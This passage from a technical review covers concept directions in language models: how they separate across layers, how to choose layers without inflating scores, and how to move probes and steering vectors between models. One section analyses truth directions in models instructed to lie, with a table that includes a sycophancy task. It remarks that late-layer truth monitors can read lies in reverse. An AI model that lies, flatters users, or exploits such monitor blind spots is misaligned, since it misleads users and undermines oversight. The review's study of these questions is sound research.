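If later layers did not change an added vector, every $A_\ell$ would be the identity and $g_k$ would reduce to $v_L \cdot v_k$, which compares the two directions directly. Direct comparison is therefore justified for a given model and concept if $v_L \cdot v_k$ predicts the measured effects as well as the full product does. Otherwise, a researcher should multiply the earlier direction by the matrices before taking its cosine with the later one. GPT-2 is old and small, and the measured effects came from small pushes,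 so anyone who relies on the answer would need to repeat the test in the model they are studying.

### How separation changes with depth

Plotting within-layer scores against depth shows where concepts separate. In the risk-taking study, directions built from the model's own choices were nearly orthogonal at every depth to those built from descriptions of people. Directions of the same kind became more alike through the first half of the model and then levelled off. Depth explained only 4.5% of the variation in cosines across all pairs, but 49% among pairs of instruction-based directions. A single average over layers is therefore reasonable for the full set of pairs but misleading for the instruction-based ones.

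Separation can also improve with depth, as it did for a city's country in *Ravel*.

*Capsule Lens* scores separation by the region a concept occupies. It finds the average direction of 50 activations with the concept and draws the narrowest cone around that direction that includes all 50. The capsule is this cone with limits on the activations' length. Given equal numbers of new examples with and without the concept, the score is the share of those inside the capsule that have the concept. A score of 0.5 means no separation. The table gives averages over all layers and concepts.

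| Concepts | Model | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in varied contexts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.225 |
| Words and quantities in maths problems | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.607 | 0.126 |
| Hand-labelled meanings | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.566 | 0.084 |
| Objects in images | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.551 | 0.093 |
| Objects in images | Qwen2-VL-2B, language layers | 0.507 | 0.016 |

A capsule with the average score for words would include about a quarter of the examples without the concept, while one with the average score for images in Qwen2-VL-2B would include over 90% of them.

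These averages don't show at which layers the concepts separate. A mean of 0.786 could come from moderate separation at every layer, or from near-perfect separation at some layers and none at others. The large standard deviation is consistent with both. For images in Qwen2-VL-2B, the standard deviation is so small that few layers or concepts can be far from 0.5.

Plotting the score by layer would still need care, because the capsule's axis is the average activation rather than a difference between two groups. If a layer adds the same long vector to every activation, the axes all point in more similar directions and the score can change, even though every difference of means stays the same and a linear probe would work just as well. The low image scores therefore don't show that the model lacks usable directions for objects.

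### A truth direction that reverses

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compute two truth directions at the same layer, one from prompts that ask for honest answers and one from prompts that ask the model to lie, and track the cosine between them across layers. They use "rotation" for the difference between these two directions, not for the change of a direction between layers.

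In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were almost parallel in the early layers. From about layer 9 they moved apart, becoming orthogonal and then nearly opposite. The same happened with most of the 156 ways of asking the model to lie, and in a task unrelated to truth, where the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right for someone sitting opposite. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation to suit the instruction.

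A simpler process would produce the same curve. Suppose the activation contains the truth of the statement along $u$ and the answer the model is about to give along $w$, where $u$ and $w$ are orthogonal and of length 1, and the answer has strength $\beta$. An honest model says "true" to true statements and a lying one says "false", so the two truth directions are $u + \beta w$ and $u - \beta w$. Their cosine is

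$$\frac{1 - \beta^2}{1 + \beta^2}.$$

The cosine between the measured directions is 1 when $\beta = 0$, 0 when $\beta = 1$ and −0.8 when $\beta = 3$. As later layers write the answer more strongly, the measured directions turn from parallel toward opposite, even though $u$ and $w$ stay fixed. Pooling equal numbers of honest and lying answers would distinguish the two accounts, because truth and answer are then uncorrelated and the difference of means for truth is $u$ again. If that direction stays stable through the late layers, the model has kept its representation of truth and added an answer to it.

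The choice of layer matters for monitoring because a truth direction fitted on honest answers at a late layer may give reversed readings when the model lies, while one fitted at an early layer would not.

Yang and colleagues score each task by the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. They then shuffle the true and false labels 10,000 times, recomputing the score each time.

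| Task | Largest drop, average over prompts | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Viewpoint | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Questions the model reliably gets wrong | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The last row was meant as a negative control, in which no rotation should occur, but its drop is significant. The sycophancy task in the third row has a larger drop that isn't significant, because more than half of the shuffled datasets had a drop at least as large as the real dataset's.

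This test shows that the raw drops can't be compared between tasks, because each task has its own chance level. It doesn't prove that the sycophancy result is noise. After shuffling, one group still contains slightly more true statements than the other by chance. The cosine ignores length, so if truth is the main thing that varies between activations, even this small imbalance could dominate both directions and make them reverse as the real ones do.

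### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

The largest drop is the maximum over 256 pairs of layers in a 32-layer model, and a maximum grows with the number of values it is taken from. The same problem arises when a researcher tests a direction at every layer and reports the best result.

In the study of cue vectors, the researchers trained a probe at every layer for each cue and dataset, chose the layer with the highest AUC on the test set, and reported that AUC. They acknowledge that this biases the scores upward. With about 137 test questions, evenly divided between the two classes, the AUC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best of 40 independent useless probes would have an average AUC of 0.61. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, perhaps 0.08 if the layers behave like ten independent ones. The best probes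 for the four cues on GPQA had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.70, so choosing the best layer could account for much of the excess over chance.

The chosen layers also look partly accidental. For the four cues on GPQA, they were 7, 12, 15 and 41 in Gemma-3 12B, and 3, 15, 32 and 33 in Gemma-3 4B. Each vector was tested only at its own layer, so a difference between two cues could come from the cues or from the layers.

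The remedy is to divide the texts into three sets, one to find the direction at every layer, one to choose the layer, and one to compute the score. When data is limited, a researcher can rotate the sets through these roles, or choose one layer or band of layers in advance and use it for all concepts. Kocielnik and colleagues used a fixed band in the middle of each model. A significance test should select the layer for the shuffled data in the same way as for the real data. Yang and colleagues' permutation test does this, so its $p$-values account for taking the maximum across layers, although the drops themselves are not corrected for it.

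Choosing a separate layer for each metric can make a direction look better than it is at any single layer. Suppose the sentiment direction has its highest split-half cosine at layer 12, its lowest overlap with formality at layer 20 and its strongest steering effect at layer 24. No single layer has all three of these values, so reporting them together is misleading. All the scores should come from the layer where someone will use the direction.

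Exactly which layer scores highest often matters less than it seems. Nettasinghe and Joseph found that for some tasks the steering effect is nearly the same across many middle and late layers. For others it rises almost steadily towards the last layer, so no fixed choice of layer suits every concept.

### Predicting where steering works

A measure that predicts the right layer before any steering would avoid part of the selection problem. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes one that needs no training. It applies the model's output step to the activations at an intermediate layer $\ell$, a technique called the logit lens. The measure, $A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)$, is the share of prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of", for which the correct word scores highest at that layer.

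Billa then used differences of means to steer Gemma-2-2B towards a chosen answer at each of its 26 layers, and measured how much that answer's probability increased. The table gives the correlations across layers. Sensitivity is the average change in the output after a small random push, so it contains no information about the concept.

| Prompts | $A_{\text{lin}}$ and steering effect | Sensitivity and steering effect | $A_{\text{lin}}$ and steering effect, controlling for depth |
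|---|---|---|---|
| Word transformations | 0.87 | −0.74 | 0.81 |
| Sequences | 0.81 | −0.83 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | −0.99 | 0.69 |
| Analogies | 0.87 | −0.92 | 0.65 |
| Geography | 0.76 | −0.73 | 0.37 |

The correlations in the first column are high, but in three of the five rows the sensitivity to random pushes predicts the steering effect even better, so much of the agreement must come from depth. $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of prompt and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering also worked best late in the model. The last column removes a linear trend with depth, but this doesn't fully remove the effect of a jump in both measures at about the same layer.

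The comparison between concepts is more convincing. Billa built 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, matched in size and wording. In five models, a concept's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77 but had little effect on concepts with $A_{\text{lin}}$ below 0.05, such as odd versus even. The correlation had been only 0.18 with prompt sets that differed in format and number of answers, so the measure is useful mainly for comparing concepts tested with similar prompts.

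Billa also tested the common practice of steering at the middle layer. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B had no useful effect. At layer 24, the gain in the answer's probability was 1.31 times the disturbance to 50 unrelated prompts. A small neural network could already extract the answers from layer 15, so the information was present but not yet in the form that the output step uses.

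The measure and the outcome are closely related by design, because both depend on how the output step treats one particular word. This favours late layers. But refusing a request isn't a single-word answer, and in Billa's demonstration with a small Llama model, steering refusal worked at the middle layer. For sentiment or honesty in longer texts, a high $A_{\text{lin}}$ for some related word would be weak evidence about the best layer.

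### Relative depth

The same layer number marks a different relative position in models of different depth. Layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B, which has 34. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. A distance of eight layers also covers 29% of the first model but 24% of the second.

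Comparing layers by relative depth assumes that a deeper model goes through the same stages, with each stage taking proportionally more layers. Billa's results allow a rough check of this assumption. The table gives the layer with the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$, with its relative depth in brackets.

| Prompts | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 23 (88%) | 29 (91%) | 30 (94%) | 26 (93%) |
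| Geography | 25 (96%) | 25 (78%) | 25 (78%) | 25 (89%) |

For arithmetic, the peaks occur at similar relative depths. For geography, they occur at the same layer number in all four models, but their relative depths span 18 percentage points. With only four models, the identical layer numbers are probably a coincidence. Still, a researcher who used the relative depth of Llama's best geography layer to choose a layer in Gemma would pick layer 20, five layers too early. Relative depth is a reasonable place to start the search in a new model, but held-out data from that model should determine the final choice.

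## Comparing directions across models

A researcher may want to compare the sentiment directions of two models. Comparing the vectors themselves requires a map between the two activation spaces, because the raw cosine between them is meaningless. The researcher can instead compare scores, such as how much steering sentiment changes formality in each model. This needs no map, because each score is computed within a single model, but the scores are comparable only if they don't depend on arbitrary details of either activation space.

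### Why the raw cosine is meaningless

If one model has 2,048 dimensions and the other has 4,096, the cosine between their vectors is undefined because the vectors have no dot product. If the dimensions are equal, the cosine depends on the arbitrary order of each model's coordinates. Swapping the first two coordinates of every activation in a model, along with the matching weights in every layer, leaves the output the same for every text. But a direction that was $(1, 0, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1, 0)$, and the cosine between the two is 0.

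The coordinates of models trained from different random starting points need not correspond, so the models' sentiment directions would probably have a cosine near 0 even if they represented sentiment in the same way. A model before and after light fine-tuning is an exception, because both versions share the same coordinates.

### Maps between activation spaces

To find an alignment map, a researcher runs the same texts through models A and B and looks for a matrix $M$ that turns A's activation for each text into B's. Suppose the activations are centred, so that each model's average is zero, and let

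$$C = \sum_x h_B(x)\,h_A(x)^\top, \qquad S_A = \sum_x h_A(x)\,h_A(x)^\top.$$

Three common methods all start from $C$.

| Method | Map from A to B | What the map can do |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with penalty $\alpha$ | $C\,(S_A + \alpha I)^{-1}$ | rotate, stretch and shear |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | $UV^\top$, where $C = UDV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition | rotate and reflect |
| Anchor projection | $C$, with each activation scaled to length 1 | rotate, and stretch directions in which the texts vary |

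Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that a linear map plus a constant relates any two models with the same tokeniser and training data. In their account, both models draw on one universal set of features, and each represents its own linear projection of that set. They acknowledge that the map may not be unique. It may also miss part of a concept's direction in the larger model. For example, a map from a model with 2,000 dimensions to one with 4,000 can reach at most 2,000 of the larger model's dimensions.

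Their direct evidence for universal features comes from sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B. A linear map turned one autoencoder's list of feature directions into the other's with less error than it did for random matrices. But this test assumes that both lists have matching features in the same positions, and there is no obvious reason for separately trained autoencoders to share an order. A component common to all features could also lower the error. Shuffling one list would give a better baseline than random matrices.

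Orthogonal Procrustes is stricter because it preserves all angles when model B has at least as many dimensions as model A. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses it to connect new models to a "Concept Atlas", a set of labelled autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, describe each direction by its cosines with the activations of 300 fixed prompts, called anchors. This gives 300 numbers in every model, whatever its dimension. Kim and Han convert these numbers into a vector in B by adding up B's anchor activations, weighted by the numbers. The two steps together are equivalent to multiplying by $C$, except for the length of the result.

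Kim and Han note that the second step doesn't exactly invert the first. The resulting error can be large. Suppose A and B are the same model, and the anchors have 100 times as much variance along the first axis as along the second. The direction $(0.3, 0.95)$ then comes back as roughly $(30, 0.95)$, which has a cosine of only 0.33 with the original. Comparing directions by their anchor cosines has a similar problem. In this example, $(0.3, 0.95)$ and $(0.3, -0.95)$ have an ordinary cosine of $-0.82$, but their lists of anchor cosines have a cosine of $+0.82$.

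### Two transfer rules

Suppose that

$$h_B = M h_A + c, \qquad h_A = N h_B + e,$$

where $N$ is the reverse map from B to A. A steering vector $\delta$ changes A's activation from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$. The matching change in B is

$$M(h_A + \delta) + c - (M h_A + c) = M\delta,$$

so a steering vector moves by $M$.

A probe direction $w$ has to give the same readings in B as in A. Substituting the reverse map gives

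$$w \cdot h_A = w \cdot (N h_B + e) = (N^\top w) \cdot h_B + w \cdot e,$$

so a probe direction moves by the transpose of the reverse map, $N^\top$. The constant $w \cdot e$ shifts every reading equally. It doesn't affect AUC, but a monitor with a fixed threshold has to correct for it.

For a rotation, $N = M^\top$, so both rules give the same vector. They also agree for anchor projection, since exchanging the two models transposes $C$. For other maps they can differ greatly. In the two-concept example, let B's activations be

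$$h_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} h_A.$$

The sentiment step $u = (1, 0)$ stays $(1, 0)$ in B, and the formality step $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(1.4, 0.8)$. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the steering vector $u$ and the clean reading direction $w = (1, -0.75)$.

| | Steering rule | Probe rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the moved $u$ in B | sentiment $+1$, formality $0$ | sentiment $+2.75$, formality $-1.25$ |
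| Reading along the moved $w$ in B | $0.25a - 0.25b$ | $a$ |

If a researcher used the steering rule to move the probe to model B, the "sentiment" reading would fall with formality as fast as it rises with sentiment. This error would look like entanglement in model B, even though both models separate the two concepts equally well.

### Do probing and steering favour the same directions?

Sadeghi and Becker first compared the two uses within each of three models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and sentiment on Yelp reviews. They used the family of directions $w_\lambda$, which runs from a strong correction for scatter at small $\lambda$ to the difference of means at large $\lambda$.

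A direction can appear to steer better only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore chose each direction's strength so that all directions changed the next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Let $\tau$ be the average within-class variance per dimension. For both concepts in all three models, reading worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. Reading along the difference of means gave an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the difference of means. The best $\lambda$ was larger for steering than for reading in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. In Gemma, reading along the difference of means barely beat chance,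 but adding that direction still steered the model.

For truthfulness, the probe direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. This may be because most of the probe direction does little to steer the model when added to the activations. Its cosine with the difference of means was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as those along the difference of means.

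The results for sentiment were less stable. An intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means on new reviews. But the probes used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained 24 words and a closing phrase. When the researchers used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. Different parts of the family of directions still worked best for reading and for steering.

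### Moving directions between three models

Sadeghi and Becker then fitted penalised least-squares maps between the models, using 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each in full and cut in half, and no concept labels. The table compares the moved directions with the target model's own. It shows how much of the target's AUC above 0.5 remains for probes, and how much of its steering effect remains for the difference of means, both as shares. Each range covers both concepts.

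| Models | Probe, probe rule | Probe, steering rule | Difference of means, steering rule | Difference of means, probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between LLaMA and Qwen | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.62 to 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.93 | 0.39 to 0.85 |
| Into Gemma | 0.86 to 0.91 | −0.10 to 0.17 | 0.44 to 0.72 | 0.21 to 0.32 |
| From Gemma | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.62 to 0.81 | −0.13 to 0.07 |

In all twelve combinations of model pair and concept, probes and steering vectors each worked best when moved with their own rule. Using the wrong rule made probes nearly useless in Gemma and removed the steering effect of Gemma's vectors in the other models. A Procrustes map, which uses the same rule for both, moved probes about as well as the probe rule in ten of the twelve cases.

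Probes also kept a larger share of their performance than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases. The same was true of a third concept, whether the model can answer a given question. Sadeghi and Becker interpret this to mean that directions for reading a concept tend to be more similar across models than directions for changing it.

The evidence for this tendency is suggestive at best. AUC has a ceiling, so a probe can lose much of its separation and still keep a high AUC. Measured by $d'$, the moved probes kept only 65% to 79% of their separation, and they did better than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in neutral text but only 13% to 47% in the concept texts, so part of the steering loss may come from the maps. The 12 cases also involve the same three models, so they are far from independent. The researchers found 9 of the 12 cases inconclusive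 by the criteria they had set in advance.

Two vectors can also share a function despite having a low cosine. When LLaMA's and Qwen's sentiment vectors were moved into Gemma, their cosines with Gemma's own difference of means were $-0.17$ and $-0.02$, but they still had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. This is probably because most of Gemma's difference of means is unrelated to sentiment. At intermediate values of $\lambda$, which suppress the unrelated part, the cosines rose to between 0.50 and 0.64.

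### Other transfer experiments

Other researchers have moved steering vectors with less data or simpler maps. Bello and colleagues moved vectors from small models to larger ones in the same family and report that the steering behaviour carried over. For example, a vector for dogs, moved from Gemma-2B to Gemma-9B, changed a continuation about a new religion into one about a dog-catcher and fleas.

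Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between two models by matching the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens the models share, without running any text through either model. They then applied the map to steering vectors from the middle of the network. The table compares their experiment with two that moved vectors between model families.

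| | Models | Data for the map | Baselines | Result compared with the target's own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families | 100,000 unembedding vectors | no steering | similar effects in most cases |
| Puri and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B to Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 texts | random directions, four other maps | 32.2 compared with 37.8 |
| Kim and Han | four families to Mistral-7B | 300 prompts | random directions | stronger refusal in some tests |

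Unembedding vectors are reading directions, because their dot products with the final activation give the logits. If two models gave the same logits and a linear map connected their activations, their unembedding vectors would follow the probe rule. Lee and colleagues nevertheless use the map between unembedding vectors to move steering vectors. This should work well if the map is close to a rotation with uniform scaling. There is some evidence that it is, because the cosines between pairs of tokens correlated strongly across most models of the same family.

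The figures for Puri and colleagues show how much steering closed the gap between the unsteered rate of on-topic outputs and 100%. They are averages over five layers and ten concepts, each at its best steering strength. Random directions scored 2.5, so most of the effect remained after the transfer between models. The choice of map made a large difference, since ordinary least squares scored only 4.6.

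In a separate test, Puri and colleagues used the maps to find the feature of the Llama model that matched a given concept. They scored the results by averaging one divided by the correct feature's rank. As the number of texts increased from 10,000 to 500,000, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.03 with least squares but rose from 0.85 to 0.97 with Procrustes. More data should normally help, so the fall suggests a numerical problem rather than a difference between the models. The unpenalised least-squares fit may have given huge weights to rarely active atlas features.

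Kim and Han attempted the most ambitious transfer, averaging directions from several model families and applying the average to a new one. In Mistral, changing the steering strength from $-5$ to $+5$ raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on prompts like those that defined the direction, and by 43 and 46 points on two other benchmarks. Random directions had little effect. But negative strengths push the model away from refusal, so the increase over the unsteered model must be smaller than these figures in at least some cases.

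Their geometric result is weaker. Directions for the same concept had an average anchor cosine of 0.79 across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. But they chose each model's layer to maximise this kind of agreement, which inflates the average somewhat and lets the supposedly unseen model's labelled examples influence the choice of layer. Anchor cosines can also be high for unrelated directions, so 0.79 has to be compared with the average anchor cosine between directions for different concepts in different models.

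Some of the agreement between models may also reflect the datasets. For mathematics, factual questions and toxicity, the positive and negative prompts came from different benchmarks, and probes moved between the four model families had an AUC of 1.00. For sentiment and emotion, both sets of prompts came from one benchmark, and the AUCs were 0.88 and 0.77. Sycophancy also used a single benchmark and reached 1.00, so the use of different benchmarks can't be the whole explanation.

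Gemma was the exception here too, with an average anchor cosine of only 0.19 with the other four models. Lee and colleagues also found unusually low similarity among the Gemma 2 models. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that a large component unrelated to the concept dominates Gemma's mean differences, which could explain the low similarity even if Gemma doesn't represent concepts differently. Repeating the anchor comparison with regularised directions would test this.

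### How a flexible map creates agreement

Suppose a researcher fits a least-squares map on 200 positive and 200 negative reviews, and model A has 4,096 dimensions. There are far more free weights than texts, so the map can normally turn every one of A's 400 activations into B's exactly. A linear map with a constant also turns averages into averages, so

$$M\,\Delta\mu_A = \Delta\mu_B.$$

The moved sentiment direction then has a cosine of exactly 1 with B's own sentiment direction. Replacing B's activations with random numbers would still give a cosine of 1.

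With more texts than dimensions, the match is usually no longer exact, but the fit is still biased towards the concept. Sentiment is the main planned difference between the two groups of reviews, so matching it reduces the error. Procrustes is less flexible, but it can still rotate any single direction onto any other. It becomes informative when it is used to match many concepts at once, because it can't change the angles between their directions.

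The remedy is to fit the map on neutral texts, choose any penalty on other neutral texts, and use the concept texts only for testing. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on general text, as did Puri and colleagues. This check matters most when maps are learned from small contrastive datasets, as in earlier work that Puri and colleagues cite.

Shuffling the labels is another control. If the researcher randomly relabels the reviews in the overfitted example, the new mean difference also has a cosine of 1 with its counterpart in B, which reveals the overfitting. The control is also useful for maps fitted on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker shuffled A's labels and compared the moved direction with B's real one. The 95th percentile of these cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 depending on the pair, so an aligned cosine of 0.6 can be strong evidence for one pair of models but not for another.

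A successful transfer with a neutral map is good evidence that two models share something about the concept, but a failed transfer is much weaker evidence that they differ, because the map may fit the concept texts poorly.

### Which scores survive a change of coordinates

Scores computed within each model don't need alignment maps, but some still depend on coordinates. To test for this, a researcher could transform all of a model's activations, change its later layers to compensate so that its outputs stay the same, and then recompute all directions. The table shows whether each score would stay the same.

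| Score | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference of means | yes | no | no |
| Cosine between pair differences, halves of a dataset, or concepts | yes | yes | no |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, or $d'$ along the difference of means | yes | yes | no |
| AUC of a probe with a fixed penalty on its weights | yes | no | no |
| $d'$ along the unpenalised LDA direction | yes | yes | yes |
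| Cosine after whitening the activations | yes | yes | yes |
| Leakage and interference after LEACE, unpenalised classifiers | yes | yes | yes |
| DCI or MIG on raw coordinates | no | yes | no |
| Steering effect of the difference of means at its own length | yes | yes | yes |
| Steering effect at a length relative to the average activation | yes | yes | no |

Any score used to compare models should at least stay the same when a model's activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled. DCI and MIG on raw coordinates fail this test. The AUC of a penalised probe also fails, unless the researcher first divides all of a model's activations by one common number, such as their average length. Standardising each coordinate separately would make the score depend on the choice of axes.

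The last column is harder to interpret, because Murphy and Brostow proved that a transformer's normalisation steps prevent its layers from undoing an arbitrary stretch. Angles within one model may therefore be meaningful, but comparing them across models can still mislead. Suppose that in model A the mean differences for sentiment and formality are at right angles and each has length 1. In model B, they are the same except that each also contains the same extra component, which has length 3 and is perpendicular to both. Their cosine is 0 in model A and 0.9 in model B. If the extra component has no effect on B's later layers, steering either concept is as clean in B as in A.

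A score that stays the same under every linear map may still not be useful. The whitened cosine, for example, can simply reproduce the correlation between the labels. The invariance also fails when there are fewer texts than dimensions. LDA, whitening and LEACE then need a penalty or a similar fix, which usually makes the result depend on the coordinates again.

### Other differences between models

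Cosines between random directions tend to be closer to zero in wider models. Random directions have an average orthogonality score of about 0.982 in 2,048 dimensions and 0.988 in 4,096. The difference is larger for $R_i^2$, the share of a direction that lies in the span of all the others. With 1,036 random directions, $R_i^2$ averages 0.51 in 2,048 dimensions and 0.25 in 4,096.

When comparing models, it's better to report the raw score alongside the score from shuffled labels in the same model than to divide by the chance level's standard deviation. Dividing makes the same overlap look worse in a wider model, because a cosine of 0.1 is 4.5 standard deviations from zero in 2,048 dimensions and 6.4 in 4,096.

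The "last token" can cover different amounts of text in different models because their tokenisers split words differently. One tokeniser may keep "unforgettable" as a single token while another splits it into three, so that the last token is only the end of the word. Puri and colleagues avoid matching tokens by taking each feature's largest activation anywhere in the text. Procrustes maps, which worked best overall, recovered the atlas features more precisely with these maximums than with averages over the text, but three of the other four kinds of map generally did better with averages. Researchers comparing single words can instead use only words that are one token in both models.

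Activation lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a length of about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A steering vector of length 5 would be half as long as an activation in LLaMA and about 0.01% as long in Gemma. Scaling steering vectors by the average activation length wasn't enough to make them comparable. A vector with 10% of the activation's length had a side effect about 100 times as large in Gemma, so Sadeghi and Becker used 1% there. Researchers also have to choose the layer by the same rule in both models, and relative depth is only a starting point for finding it.

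A comparison should use the same texts for both models, but the texts may be harder for one model than for the other. If both probes reach an AUC of 0.99, the dataset is too easy to show which model separates the concept better. If the labels depend on the model, the same questions define a different concept for each model. In Sadeghi and Becker's work, the sets of questions that the models couldn't answer matched only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.56 to 0.65. The models' directions for "unknown" therefore came from different groups of questions.

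A model that doesn't represent a concept can look perfectly disentangled. If a model has no usable representation of formality, a classifier can't read formality from its sentiment direction, and steering sentiment can't systematically change the formality of its output. The same happens with a small model that has not learned which language people speak in a given city. Before comparing isolation, a researcher should check that both models represent and use both concepts. For facts, one can keep only the questions that both models answer correctly, although this favours easy facts.

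### What "model B is more disentangled than model A" requires

A claim that directions interfere less in model B than in model A has to specify the concepts, the estimator and whether it concerns reading or steering. The estimator matters because B might show less interference than A with differences of means but more with probes. The comparison also has to use the same balanced texts for both models, with enough texts to estimate every direction reliably. The data used to choose the layer must be separate from the data used to compute the scores.

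Steering comparisons across models should hold the intended effect constant, as with two vectors in one model. Suppose a sentiment vector raises sentiment by 1.0 and formality by 0.3 in model A, while in model B it raises sentiment by 0.5 and formality by 0.2. If the effects grow in proportion to steering strength, raising sentiment by 1.0 in B would raise formality by 0.4, so A isolates sentiment better, even though B had the smaller side effect at the original strengths. Each model also needs its own random-vector and fluency checks.

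One pair of concepts isn't enough to support a general claim about the models. If model B did better on 12 of 20 independent pairs, chance alone would produce a result at least that good 25% of the time. Pairs that share a concept aren't independent, so they would provide even weaker evidence.

A claim about a kind of model, such as larger models, needs evidence from several models of that kind. If model B is larger than model A, it probably also differs in training data, tokeniser and fine-tuning, and any of these could explain the difference in their scores. Training the same architecture from several random starting points would show how much the score varies by chance. With only two models, a researcher can support a narrower claim about those two, for example that steering with a difference of means changed formality less in B than in A for the same gain in sentiment.
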